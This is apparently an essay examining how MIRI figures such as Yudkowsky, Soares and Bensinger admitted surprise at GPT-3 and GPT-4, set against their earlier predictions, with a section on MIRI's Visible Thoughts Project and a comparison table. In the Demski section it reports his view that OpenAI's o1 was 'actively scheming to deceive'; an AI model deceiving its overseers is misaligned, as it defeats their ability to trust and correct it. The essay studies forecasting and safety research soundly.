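His answer is hard to test. He had thought survival more likely than not with GPT-5 and gave no probability for GPT-6, and OpenAI's product names may not match the jumps in size he had in mind.

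He also told Patel that he had tried to allow for further surprises of the same kind, so that he wasn't "predictably updating in the same direction every time like an idiot". This refers to a rule of probability. If someone will soon see a piece of evidence, their present belief should equal the average of the beliefs they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

belief now = P(surprise) × belief after a surprise + P(no surprise) × belief after no surprise

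Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that adding layers can lead to general intelligence. The forecaster would raise this to 30% if the next model did surprisingly well and lower it to 10% if it didn't. If both results are equally likely, the average is 20%, which matches the current estimate. But a forecaster who has been surprised several times, and now thinks the next model has an 80% chance of doing surprisingly well, should raise the estimate to 26% now (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%) instead of waiting for the next model.

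Yudkowsky gave no numbers, so nobody can check how well he followed the rule, but the dates suggest he followed it late. In November 2021 he said he was unpleasantly surprised by how little design such systems need. Fifteen months later, on Bankless, he still doubted that this kind of technology would lead to the end of the world. GPT-4 then surprised him in the same direction again.

His own account of the history is less one-sided. He told Patel that from 2015 to 2017 he had repeatedly seen things move faster than he anticipated, and had begun to fear that little time was left. In 2019 and 2020 "stuff slowed down a bit", and he again expected to have more time. "I made most of my negative updates as of five years ago," he said, and since then events had, if anything, taken longer than he thought they would. He described those years as slow even though GPT-3 came out in 2020 and he had told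 Christiano that a great deal seemed to click at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The two claims are compatible, since after 2017 he may have feared that some other method would succeed very soon, while expecting little from the language models that in fact kept improving.

Patel found it strange that Yudkowsky's basic picture hadn't changed in fifteen or twenty years, despite the success of deep learning and then of language models. Yudkowsky said it had changed a lot. Back then he had talked about having the very first AI carry out "coherent extrapolated volition", a scheme in which the machine works out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and then acts on it. He now called this "actually a stupid idea even at the time". So he had been too hopeful about what people could get an AI to do, as well as too doubtful about large networks.

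### The near-human period

Patel then asked whether the steady improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had made Yudkowsky more inclined to expect a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky said that over time he had come to expect "a bit more" that AI would stay near human level for a while, with strange results. He said GPT-4 was already "hanging out for longer in a weird, near-human space" than he had pictured.

GPT-4 had been public for about two weeks, so Yudkowsky can't have meant that model alone. He presumably meant the line of models since GPT-3, which was nearly three years old.

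Yudkowsky thought this was, to some extent, a predictable sort of mistake. AI was always going to acquire its abilities in some order, but he said "it was much easier to visualize the endpoint", where a machine has all of them, than a stage where it has some and lacks others. He had therefore given too little thought to that middle stage. He called this neglect "in retrospect, a bias", and said part of the trouble was that it is hard to predict when such a stage will come.

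This explanation fits an exchange in 2021, when Ngo asked him for any early predictions about what AI would do before it became generally intelligent and he couldn't think of one. Someone who had mostly pictured the endpoint would have few predictions about the years before it.

Neglecting the middle stage could make a person too vague about what GPT-4 would be like or how long such models would last, but it wouldn't lead anyone to believe that adding layers would stop working. That was a separate belief about what large networks can't learn, and it needs its own explanation.

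He judged himself less harshly for not having foreseen language models. He said that in 2012 he would not have picked them as the way forward, and that they had turned out "more uncannily semi-human" than he would "justly" have predicted from what he knew then. By "justly" he seems to have meant that the evidence available in 2012 didn't support the right answer, so missing it was not a fault in his reasoning. But he could have worked out that there would be a middle stage without knowing anything about language models.

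Patel asked how long AI would stay near human level, and Yudkowsky shrugged. When Patel later treated this as agreement that it would stay there a while, Yudkowsky objected that a shrug "is not the same as" knowing that it will. He said an AI that became better than any human at programming might not stay near human level for long, while one that was no better than people at building AI might stay there until its makers completed the next giant training run. He also disliked the phrase "human-level", because such a system would fail in ways that no human does and would do other things much faster.

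Near the end of the interview, Patel suggested that going from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was a smaller jump than going from a chimpanzee to a human. Yudkowsky answered that "we bit off a whole chunk of chimp to human" between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He was arguing that the step was large, which fits his expectation of sudden jumps.

But the remark is also a concession, given what he told Ngo in 2021. He had suspected then that AI without much general intelligence would not get as far as the village idiot, and he had attributed GPT-3's skills to a shallow kind of learning that large networks do well. If GPT-4 had covered a good part of the distance between chimpanzees and humans, and if it was mostly a larger network of the same kind, then shallow learning had achieved some of what he had expected only deeper learning to achieve. He could still reply that OpenAI had added some new idea, which was impossible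 to rule out because GPT-4's design was secret. He made the remark in passing and didn't say what he meant by "a chunk."

### One network in place of several systems

Yudkowsky first answered "Very little" when Patel asked how his model of intelligence had changed. When Patel returned to the question later, Yudkowsky said he had expected an intelligent machine to contain "multiple specialized systems". He meant parts that each do their own work for the whole, as the brain's visual cortex does by processing what the eyes see, rather than a separate system for each job, such as driving a car.

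The programmers repeat the same design in each layer of a transformer, and training determines what each layer ends up doing. They don't assign one layer to grammar and another to arithmetic. Some parts may well specialise, but without anyone having planned it.

Yudkowsky explained this by saying that if one route to intelligence needs only more layers and every other route needs something more, people will get there by adding layers first, "because humans are such shitty programmers". If that is right, he was wrong about what people would manage to build first, but he could still believe that a carefully designed mind is possible and perhaps far more efficient. He evidently did believe something like this, since later in the interview he worried that if researchers ever understood what goes on inside GPT-4, they would know how to rebuild it "much, much smaller".

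Yudkowsky's admission stops short of the strong scaling hypothesis. He conceded only that size, data and computing power are what programmers find easiest to supply. GPT-4 is consistent with both views, because it shows that a large network can do a great deal but not whether a cleverly designed small one could do the same.

Yudkowsky thought the news was bad for alignment, because people can see less and less of what such programs are doing inside. He made the same complaint the main point of his first answer in a discussion with the podcaster Coleman Hughes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. According to the transcript Aaronson posted in July 2023, Hughes asked why AI was going to destroy everyone when ChatGPT seemed so nice, and Yudkowsky began, "We don't understand the things that we build."

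He also used the mistake about specialised systems to retell his old debate with Hanson. He told Patel that Hanson had expected many separate systems, each built by hand for its own field and full of human knowledge. Yudkowsky had expected "a carefully crafted architecture with a bunch of subsystems", which would learn from data in any field. Instead, people just stacked more layers. By his account, both predictions were wrong in the same direction, Hanson's by more.

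Yudkowsky had used the same scale in 2021, but what he told Patel is a better admission because he named the belief that was wrong. The scale is still a generous way to measure his error. It runs from hand-built systems to systems that learn everything, and on it he was closer to right than Hanson. On a different scale, from expecting progress through cleverer designs to expecting it through more computing power, Hanson was right about some of the argument.

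This time Yudkowsky said that Gwern Branwen, not he, had won the debate, though from a position "well to the Yudkowsky side of Yudkowsky". He also said that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had made better predictions than his own.

Gwern Branwen is an odd choice as winner of a 2008 debate, because he too doubted that size would be enough until GPT-3 convinced him. In an August 2024 interview with Patel, he described GPT-3 as the decisive public evidence for a view of AI that he linked with Legg, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He pictured intelligence as a search over many small programs, and progress as the result of computing power, data, and trial and error. He therefore learned from GPT-3 more quickly than Yudkowsky did, which had put him well ahead by 2023. Legg is a better example of someone who held such a view beforehand.

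### The endpoint and the path

Patel repeatedly objected that Yudkowsky's theory led to an extreme conclusion, the death of everyone, yet seemed to predict nothing that would happen on the way there. He compared this to an economist announcing that a depression will destroy civilisation within ten years, but who can't name any smaller event that the same theory implies. Patel wanted to see some of those smaller predictions first.

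Yudkowsky said it is "easier to predict the endpoint than it is to predict the path". A person playing Go against DeepMind's program AlphaGo can be sure of losing without knowing any of the moves that will beat them. He thought that one can similarly foresee where superhuman AI leads without foreseeing GPT-4.

He said much the same about deep learning, the method behind these networks. He hadn't seen it coming, and he "would have been much more worried in 2001" if he had. He compared his position to that of a biologist who understands natural selection, which explains an animal's organs once somebody has looked at them but seldom predicts them. He thought theories of intelligence were more like Darwin's theory than Newton's theory of gravity, which astronomers used to work out where Neptune was before they found it with a telescope.

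The comparison with AlphaGo has a weakness. People are confident that AlphaGo will win because they have repeatedly watched it win. Confidence about the outcome with a superintelligence has to come from theory alone, because nobody has observed one.

This defense is also in tension with what he had said about the near-human period about an hour earlier, when he explained that he misjudged GPT-4 partly because the endpoint was so much easier to picture than the stages before it. The two remarks don't contradict each other, since he could be right about the endpoint and still have paid too little attention to those stages. But an outcome isn't more likely because it is easy to picture. Since he had admitted that the vividness of the endpoint distorted his view of the stages before it, a listener could fairly wonder whether it also made him too sure of the endpoint.

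Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't making a bold prediction. He said many of his successes had come from hearing somebody announce that a development was thirty years off and replying, "You don't know that." He called such replies "anti-predictions". In his view, most possible futures have no humans in them, so a person who is properly unsure about the future should expect a bad outcome. Expecting survival is the narrow claim, and it resembles a lottery ticket holder's belief that the chances are even because the only outcomes are winning and losing.

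By that standard, he did not follow his own method in his earlier view of language models. "Stack more layers won't do this" is as definite a claim about an unknown limit as "AI is thirty years off", and he had no better grounds for it. He came much closer to his usual practice when he told Patel that GPT-4 might be the last big improvement and that GPT-6 might end the world. That range of outcomes was so wide that very little a future model did could surprise him.

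Patel brought up Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as someone who had anticipated the success of larger networks. Patel said that some people with good track records disagreed with Yudkowsky about doom. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't turn down a debate with Sutskever, and added, "I admit that I did specialize in doom rather than LLMs."

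## What Soares, Bensinger and others at MIRI said

Yudkowsky told Patel that GPT-4 had gone further than he expected, but didn't say in which abilities. Rob Bensinger was more specific in October 2023, while arguing online with Matthew Barnett about whether GPT-4's grasp of human values should have made MIRI more hopeful. Bensinger wrote that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted "GPT-3 or GPT-4 levels of NLP ability so early". (NLP is natural language processing, the use of computers to handle ordinary speech and writing.) By early he meant, for example, that AI had reached this level before it could match people in general science. He called it "an update to some of our models of AI". Barnett quoted the remark in a footnote to *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the essay they were arguing about.

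Bensinger said that AI had acquired language before science. This is more specific than saying that a model went "further than I expected", which leaves out how far the speaker expected it to go and on what scale. A reader can check the order of the two abilities without knowing what dates Bensinger had in mind. If a program can write like GPT-4 and still be a poor scientist, then using language well takes less general intelligence than he and Yudkowsky had supposed.

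Still, "didn't predict" is a weaker claim than "predicted the opposite", since people may never have thought about the order of events. Barnett guessed that MIRI had expected AI to understand language only just before it became generally intelligent. He cited a 2010 exchange in which somebody wrote that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Yudkowsky replied "Well said", and added that he would have to try to remember the line. Although he was praising a line rather than making a forecast, his reply does suggest that he thought of understanding language as one of the last abilities AI would gain.

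Bensinger made the admission only for himself and Yudkowsky. In the same argument, he spoke for Soares as well when he denied that skill with language was a major reason for optimism about alignment.

### What Soares said

Soares seems to have made no comparable statement about GPT-3 or GPT-4 between 2020 and 2023. He came closest in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), his response to a report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith had put the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Soares put it at 77% or more, partly because he was 85% sure that the necessary kind of AI would be possible by then.

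To explain that 85%, Soares wrote that 15 years earlier people had called general AI far off because computers couldn't recognise images, play Go or write simple programs, and that "basically all that has fallen". He also said he had tried to adjust his beliefs so that AI progress would surprise him about equally often in each direction, and "ended up expecting a bunch of progress". Yudkowsky described the same rule to Patel two years later. Soares's account implies that progress had surprised him mostly by its speed, but he didn't say which developments had surprised him. Carlsmith, not Soares, brought up GPT-3 in this part of the discussion, as the kind of system that might bring powerful AI within five years if scaled up. Soares thought there was still a decent chance that new insights would matter a lot.

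Soares also gave some idea of the order in which he expected AI to gain skills. He thought good computer programming and good theorem proving were "a hair's breadth away from full AGI already" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Carlsmith objected that this assumed AI would take over human mental work nearly all at once, when it might well manage short tasks long before long ones. Soares conceded that he had exaggerated slightly, but he still said that certain kinds of theorem proving would come just before the end. This forecast is easier to check than most in the dispute, and it shows that he too expected the hard skills to arrive close together.

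*Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, by Soares and Bensinger in 2022, answered Ngo's complaint that Yudkowsky had spent too much time on AIs that improve themselves. One critic read them as saying they had changed their minds and now thought people might fumble their way to a very powerful AI before it had done much to improve itself. The critic asked why they had ever expected anything else, since AI seemed to be getting better at software engineering at about the same pace as at other things. If the critic read them correctly, they had changed their minds about how AI would become powerful, not about what a language model could do.

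Soares was much plainer in October 2025, when Spencer Greenberg interviewed him for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* Greenberg said that ten years earlier he wouldn't have thought an AI could be as general as ChatGPT and still fail at things a 14-year-old can do. Soares answered, "It surprised me too," and said he would not have predicted that so many tasks "could all fall to one AI that wasn't that smart".

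Bensinger had said something similar two years before. Both he and Soares were surprised that a program could have such wide abilities without the deeper intelligence they had expected to go with them. Yudkowsky, by contrast, told Patel that he had thought adding layers would stop working sooner. Soares didn't say that he had ever believed that.

He explained the surprise with a saying he had heard from someone else, that whenever AI solves a problem, people learn something about building smarter machines and also learn that the problem was easier than they thought. Chess players use intuition, creativity and a sense of what the opponent is thinking, so it "wasn't totally crazy" to suppose that a computer would need all of these to play well. Then computers won by other methods. He thought AI systems at the time relied on "shallow pieces of thinking and huge amounts of practice", like a person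 who can think coherently for only 30 seconds but has practiced for eons. He warned that this comparison might be "total garbage". The comparison is very similar to Yudkowsky's 2021 account of GPT-3's shallow generality.

Soares added in his own defence that almost everybody in AI was surprised too, and that he knew of nobody who had predicted that so much of what is easy for people would be easy for machines. He also said that ten years earlier he would have told Greenberg to expect a surprise somewhere, and was fairly sure he had told some people so, though he might not be able to find "receipts". Even with proof, that forecast would deserve little credit, because it specifies no task or date and almost anything could fulfil it.

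He had also changed how he talks about general intelligence. Before language models, he discussed when humanity would achieve it, as though it were a single event. By 2025 he was calling generality "a spectrum" and ChatGPT "somewhat general". He told Clearer Thinking that he had switched from alignment research to writing mainly because the rest of AI "just went much faster". He didn't say how much of that speed he attributed to language models.

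### Why MIRI dropped its main research in 2020

MIRI had begun to retreat from that research in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 came out. Its leaders' favourite projects, which dated from 2017, were attempts to find a way to build AI whose thinking people could follow and that didn't rely on gradient descent, the training method behind GPT-3. In that year's strategy update, MIRI (2020) quoted Soares as saying that this work had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

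Soares wasn't sure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. Hope faded partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how soon general AI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. MIRI wasn't short of money, having received more than $6 million that year. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the 2017 projects, and others moved to different experiments. MIRI also continued its more theoretical work, on subjects such as what it means for something to be an agent.

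The update doesn't mention GPT-3 or language models. A search for an alternative to gradient descent looks less promising when gradient descent has just produced something remarkable, and Soares may have had this in mind when he mentioned how far off general AI might be. But he didn't say so, and MIRI had already reported disappointment with the concrete results in December 2019, before GPT-3 existed.

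### The Visible Thoughts Project

A year later, in November 2021, MIRI announced a planned experiment on language models called the Visible Thoughts Project, in a post by Soares (MIRI, 2021). It aimed to train a model to write out its thinking before it produced an answer, so that people could read the thinking and step in if they didn't like it. MIRI chose text adventures like those of AI Dungeon, in which a player types an action and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next.

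Human authors would first write complete adventures, or "runs", of about 1,000 steps. Each step would contain about 50 words of story, a short action by the player and, on average, 250 words of the author's thoughts about what should come next. In MIRI's sample, the player hears a shout at a school of magic. In the thoughts, the author notes that the shout came from Morven, a fire mage who has just seen a zombie, and that the player's roommate Lior recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. Lior therefore says he hopes nobody is about to set the Academy on fire. The thoughts come before the line they lead to, because MIRI didn't want explanations that an author made up afterwards.

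MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs it accepted. MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) also announced another $1 million for producing ten times as many. A run would be about 300,000 words and take a skilled author about two months. MIRI guessed that it would need around 100 runs, or 20 years of one author's work.

It would then retrain GPT-3, or a similar model, to do two jobs. One was to predict the author's next thought from the story so far. The other was to predict the next piece of story from the story so far plus a thought. In each case training would reduce the model's prediction error, measured as log loss:

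thought loss = −log P(author's thought | history)

story loss = −log P(author's text | history, thought)

The finished model would alternate between writing a thought and using it to write the next part of the story. MIRI would test whether the thoughts were informative by seeing whether an untrained reader could use them to predict what happened next. To check whether the thoughts affected the story, it would also change one and see whether the story changed to match.

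The plan roughly shows what MIRI expected from language models in late 2021. Soares wrote that English paragraphs were among the things AIs were best at making. He found it plausible that GPT-3 would "prove wholly unable to make use of this dataset", in which case GPT-4 or a later system might manage. He also thought that training on written thoughts could make models more capable, for instance by keeping a story consistent, so MIRI had first tried the project privately in mid-2021. MIRI made it public because the private work was too slow, the likely gain in capability was modest, and others were already publishing related results.

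MIRI took these models seriously enough to spend up to $1.2 million on data for them, and to worry about improving them by accident. But it wasn't relying on them as a route to safe AI. Soares wrote that he personally had little hope in plans that rely on an AI having readable thoughts, and that he and Yudkowsky wanted evidence about whether an AI's thoughts could be made readable at all. He also wanted to find people who could run projects, because MIRI was short of them. In 2023, Bensinger mentioned the project as a sign that MIRI was interested in using AI's progress in language for alignment. He added that finding such progress slightly useful is very different from thinking it solves a major part of the problem.

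The project ended quietly. In March 2023 MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes and began paying $10 a step, or about $10,000 for a full run. It stopped recruiting writers that October and shut the project down on 31 May 2024, without giving a reason. (On its page for writers, MIRI dates the closure to May 2023, evidently by mistake, since the same page has recruitment stopping five months after that.)

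AI companies meanwhile got their models to reason in writing by a different method, which Soares described to Clearer Thinking in 2025. They have a model produce long chains of reasoning about a problem, such as a mathematical puzzle, and reinforce the chains that lead to the correct answer. MIRI had seen early on that a language model might think aloud and become more capable by doing so, but it had planned on 20 author-years of thoughts written by people, which this method doesn't need.

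### The 2024 strategy update

In January 2024 MIRI published its next strategy update, written by Malo Bourgon. He wrote that in 2021 and 2022 MIRI had looked for better plans, done some smaller-scale research, talked with other people working on AI risk, and written essays setting out its views. He didn't mention GPT-3 in that part. He discussed language models only in the part on 2023, where he wrote that "GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of us expected."

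Bourgon called this "a further pessimistic update for some of us". They had already thought that general AI might be close. The new models made it seem more plausible that people could build an AI able to destroy the world with few or no further advances in algorithms. Yudkowsky had revised the same belief about scale when talking to Patel. But Bourgon didn't say who "some of us" were, so we can't treat his statement as the admission that Soares hadn't yet made. He also didn't name any particular ability that had impressed them.

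He listed the models first among his reasons for putting more effort into reaching policymakers and the public. His other reasons were that both groups had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected, and that well-known AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had spoken up about it. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described communication and policy as the institute's "new top priority".

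Bourgon also reported a poll from the autumn of 2023, in which most of MIRI's researchers estimated how long it would be until general AI. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, and one person answered 52. He gave no earlier poll to compare it with, so we can't tell from these figures how much GPT-4 had changed anyone's estimate.

### Abram Demski on misinterpretation

Abram Demski, who was on MIRI's research staff in 2020, admitted in 2024 that he had misjudged how well language models would do what people want. His colleagues had instead misjudged what the models would be able to do. Demski wrote that GPT-4 doesn't make the "naive misinterpretations" that people discussed in the early days of AI safety. For example, if someone asks it for a plan to manufacture paperclips, it doesn't propose turning all the matter in the solar system into paperclips.

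This surprised one commenter, who had understood MIRI's position to be that it never predicted such behaviour from AIs, and that GPT-4 had therefore changed nobody's mind there. The commenter asked whether Demski had disagreed with the others, whether the others were misremembering what they used to think, or whether there was some finer distinction.

Demski replied that he more or less agreed with Yudkowsky's account that teaching an AI to predict what people want is different from making it want the same things. But he had often used cases like the paperclips in his own arguments, and he would have expected it to be hard to build a system that "correctly interprets and correctly cares about human requests" as well as GPT-4 does. He thought safety was "easier than I anticipated at this particular level of capability", though he didn't think this made AI safe.

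He acknowledged that he had drawn a different lesson from recent progress than others at MIRI. He thought language models were evidence for Christiano's side in some of Christiano's debates with Yudkowsky, though he said he would have to think harder to work out which ones. He limited the point to systems about as intelligent as GPT-4, in which he saw no clear difference between caring about something and merely modelling it. He expected caring and modelling to diverge as AIs became more intelligent, and thought this had already begun with o1, a later OpenAI model, which he described as "actively scheming to deceive".

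## How specific the admissions were, and which capabilities they named

People learn little from an admission of surprise unless they can find out what the person had expected. Suppose a forecaster wrote in 2019 that no program would pass a bar exam before 2030. That specific prediction turned out to be wrong when GPT-4 passed one. If the forecaster only says in 2023 that GPT-4 went further than expected, nobody else can tell how far off the expectation was, or whether it was ever more than a vague feeling.

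Branwen's admission in *The Scaling Hypothesis* is a fair standard for comparison. It was also a recollection, but it included a number. He had expected the returns to size to be falling off by the time models reached about 100 billion parameters. MIRI's admissions include nothing that specific, so readers have to look for its people's earlier expectations in what they wrote before GPT-3.

### What Yudkowsky and MIRI wrote before GPT-3

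Much of the dated evidence on neural networks comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 blog posts. In one he complained that people were still selling neural networks as the revolutionary new idea in AI, though they had not produced real AI in thirty years. He added that this alone didn't support any particular conclusion. Elsewhere he mocked the argument that a network must become intelligent because it is parallel and complicated, like a brain. He thought the usual trained network resembled a brain about as closely as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. He told one commenter that he was "no fan of neurons".

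Readers still argue about these posts. They are good evidence that he didn't think much of neural networks, because somebody who expected the method to succeed would probably not have written about it in this tone. His defenders say that he was attacking a bad inference, from one shared feature to all the others, and it is logically possible to reject that inference and still think neural networks will work. It is hard to infer anything more exact about his views from the posts, because they give no date, task or limit that a later network could exceed.

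Yudkowsky didn't back the main rival to neural networks either. This was symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules of logic for the machine to reason with. He wrote in 2008 that the usual systems of this type would not yield general intelligence even on "a computer the size of the moon". He doesn't seem to have made an equally definite claim about scaling neural networks. In a book chapter from the same year, he acknowledged that they had grown more powerful over the decades, but complained that nobody could see how a network reached its decisions. He feared a future in which all the mature, powerful techniques were ones that couldn't produce a safe AI.

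The published debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky is a richer source, though the reviewer in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* found it painful to extract clear predictions from its 700 pages. Yudkowsky guessed there that about ten insights separated the AI of the day from human-level AI, and at one point that it might be only one or two important ones. He thought the quality of a mind mattered more than its size or speed. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but he thought this tells us very little because the species almost certainly differ mostly in their algorithms. Someone with these views would not have expected OpenAI to get GPT-3 by making GPT-2 about a hundred times larger. The debate is the best evidence from before 2020 that Yudkowsky expected scaling to disappoint, but readers have to infer that expectation from his other claims.

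There is less to find on language. While dismissing Cyc, the hand-built database of common-sense facts, he wrote, "Knowledge isn't being able to repeat back English statements." He proposed replacing every English name in the program with a meaningless code and seeing what it could still do. He was warning against mistaking words for understanding, and he gave no hint of when a program would write good English. His "Well said" of 2010, about the difficulty of understanding a sentence, is closer to a forecast. MIRI's first technical research agenda, from 2014, made clear that bad language skills were not what worried MIRI. It assumed that a superintelligence would be good with language, which leaves open whether much weaker systems would be.

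In the debate, Yudkowsky argued that humanlike skill in one field needs most of a mind behind it, and biology research was one of his examples. When Bensinger said in 2023 that language had come before science, half of the expectation behind his surprise was therefore on record, because Yudkowsky had written that science would come late. The evidence that language was also expected to come late is mainly two words of praise.

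In the debate, Yudkowsky also thought that an AI with the right design could do without most of what people have learned and written down. This prediction fits language models badly, and none of the later admissions covers it. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without studying any human games, which he counted as support. Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly. GPT-3 and GPT-4 then acquired their abilities from an enormous quantity of human writing. The reviewer doesn't side with either man, since the answer depends on whether language models or game-playing programs turn out to matter more for general intelligence. By 2023, though, everyone was arguing about language models, and an admission on this point would have been easy to check against the text.

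Accounts of the years just before GPT-3 have often relied on memory, which is risky. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claimed that in about 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky had still considered symbolic AI more promising than deep learning. The commenter later found the old Facebook exchanges and, in January 2026, added a note admitting to having misremembered important details.

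### Whether he had written that more layers would fail

Yudkowsky told Fridman in March 2023 that "back in the day" he used to go around saying that stacking more transformer layers would not get all the way to general intelligence. He can't have said this about transformers before 2017, when Google researchers introduced them. His wording also suggests that he said it in conversation. No dated statement of the claim from before GPT-3 seems to have turned up, so for that period it is known only from his later recollection.

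The earliest written version found is from autumn 2021, when Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed GPT-3. That was after GPT-3 and well before GPT-4, so the two models need separate treatment. We can only infer what Yudkowsky expected before GPT-3 from the 2008 debate or rely on his memory, but he had put a doubt in writing before GPT-4.

However, he doubted in 2021 that larger networks alone would reach general intelligence. In 2023 he said that GPT-4 had gone further than he thought adding layers would take it, which concerns a limit somewhere short of general intelligence. He never wrote down where he thought that limit was, and GPT-4 could exceed it without contradicting his written doubt from 2021.

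He came closest to naming a limit in the same conversation with Ngo. He imagined reading a headline that GPT-4 had begun to write reasonable science papers that were actually correct, and said he was "pretty sure that exact thing doesn't happen". For a GPT-5 with the same architecture, more layers and more training, he still largely said no. He was more careful when he asked himself whether people could use such shallow learning in any way at all to produce the papers within five years, by the autumn of 2026. If it happened, he would want to know whether the shallow learning had by then added up to something deep. He couldn't absolutely rule out a system that did science by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but it would surprise him.

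GPT-4 did not write such papers, so his most concrete forecast about it was right, but that forecast didn't cover the things that later surprised him. He also shared Ngo's sense that mathematics needs shallower thinking than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go. That gives a rough order, from shallowest to deepest, of Go, mathematics, and science good enough to invent nanotechnology. He didn't say where language belonged in it.

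Yudkowsky had a reason for giving so few details. He told Ngo that if a theory about how AI becomes capable is true, publishing it does the world a disservice, and if it is false, arguments based on it are unsound. This is a coherent reason to keep quiet, but other people can't give him credit for predictions they never saw. A known solution is to run the prediction through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that nobody can practically turn back, and publish only the string. Years later the forecaster reveals the prediction, and anyone can run the function again to check that it matches. None of Yudkowsky's admissions refers back to a prediction sealed in this way.

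Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, gave a different explanation under the fundraising post, though he couldn't speak for Yudkowsky with authority. In his experience, Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about which kind of program would become generally intelligent, and offered his guesses with "a sort of casual shrug". Sabien accepted that some of the guesses had turned out wrong, but thought they had never been essential to MIRI's case. If he is right, it is unsurprising that nobody kept a careful record of them. The admissions would also be less informative, because someone who got a casual guess wrong may have little reason to change his mind about anything else.

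### The statements compared

The table below leaves out Yudkowsky's July 2020 tweet, in which he claimed a victory but admitted nothing, and Demski's surprise, which was about how well GPT-4 did what people wanted. It includes some later statements because they refer to the same models.

| Date | Speaker | Model | What exceeded expectation | Earlier prediction on record | Stated change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
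| September 2021 | Yudkowsky, to Christiano | Deep learning of 2015–2020, including GPT-3 | Events were more extreme than his own view | General position in the 2008 debate | "a case of me being wrong" |
| Autumn 2021 | Yudkowsky, to Ngo | GPT-3 | Speed of progress; how shallow a task it was | None came to his mind | "some amount" of evidence |
| November 2021 | Yudkowsky | None named | How little design is necessary, and how much computing power helps | Yes, in general terms: algorithms matter more than hardware | "very unpleasantly surprising" |
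| February 2023 | Yudkowsky, on Bankless | ChatGPT | That it arrived before the end of the world | None found | None |
| March 2023 | Yudkowsky, to Fridman | GPT-4 | How far neural networks went; no clear final step | Doubt about layers, 2021 | Said his intuition had been wrong |
| April 2023 | Yudkowsky, to Patel | GPT-4 | How far more layers went | Doubt about layers, 2021 | From doubting that layers suffice to "I don't know" |
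| April 2023 | Yudkowsky, to Patel | GPT-4 | Time spent near human level | Yes: in 2008 he called a smooth rise to human level unlikely | Expects it "a bit more" |
| April 2023 | Yudkowsky, to Patel | Large networks in general | No need for several specialised systems | Not found in the debate | Named the mistake, but gave no size |
| October 2023 | Bensinger, for himself and Yudkowsky | GPT-3 and GPT-4 | Language so early, before general science | Science late: yes. Language late: one approving reply in 2010 | "an update to some of our models" |
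| January 2024 | Bourgon, for "some of us" | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How impressive they were | None cited | "a further pessimistic update" |
| October 2025 | Soares | ChatGPT | So many tasks for one AI that wasn't very smart | None found | None in numbers; now calls generality a spectrum |

No entry in the last column includes a number. Any earlier predictions are usually broad positions on how AI works, so readers have to decide what those positions implied about a program that predicts text.

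### Four kinds of surprise

In a review quoted under the fundraising post, Clara Collier credits Yudkowsky with admitting that he was wrong to be so sceptical of neural networks. He did admit this, but her description covers several independent mistakes.

Yudkowsky most often said he was surprised by how far scaling went. His older writing supports this surprise better than the others, because he had argued for years that algorithms mattered more than hardware. But it is also the vaguest about abilities, and it isn't certain that scaling deserves the credit. The reviewer of the Hanson debate cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told Fridman that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred small things. A commenter on the review replied that the main difference seemed to be far more computing power, plus the engineering needed to use it. If Altman's description is more accurate, Yudkowsky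 may have attributed his surprise partly to the wrong cause.

The speakers name two abilities when they say that language came before science. Bensinger's version is the clearest, but Yudkowsky had said something related to Ngo in 2021. He said GPT-3 was some evidence that AI was advancing faster than he had expected, and some evidence that its task needed shallower thinking than he had expected. He described a general pattern in which the things AI does surprisingly early turn out to need surprisingly little depth. Many people had thought Go, for example, would require deep thought. Many had also thought driving would suit machine learning, which then did poorly on the last 0.1% of road conditions.

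If a program writes a good essay ten years earlier than expected, AI could be ten years ahead of schedule, or essays could be easier than they looked and AI could be on schedule. Only the first explanation means that general intelligence is closer. A single result can't show how much each explanation contributes, but the next few might, because an AI that is ahead of schedule should start doing other hard things early too. Yudkowsky said there was some amount of each. Soares's 2025 remark about an AI that "wasn't that smart" is closer to the second.

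The length of the near-human period is the surprise with the clearest earlier prediction, because Yudkowsky said in 2008 that a smooth rise to average human ability would count somewhat against him. But he never said how long a near-human period he had pictured. Two years near human level would be a large error for someone who had expected a week and a small one for someone who had expected eighteen months. His statement that he had come to expect such a period "a bit more" is consistent with either.

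Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that he had once argued to Hanson that people can design cars without a specialised "Car Design Cortex", though they do have a visual cortex. He said GPT-3 had then generalised more, with a simpler design, than even he had been arguing for. The reviewer searched the published debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and didn't find the argument. Yudkowsky may have made it somewhere else, or he may remember the gist of what he said better than the words. He did claim in the debate that only a few insights were missing, but that didn't commit him to a simple design or a complicated one. The reviewer notes that steering a rocket depends on a few basic insights, yet rockets are complicated machines.

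### What the admissions left out

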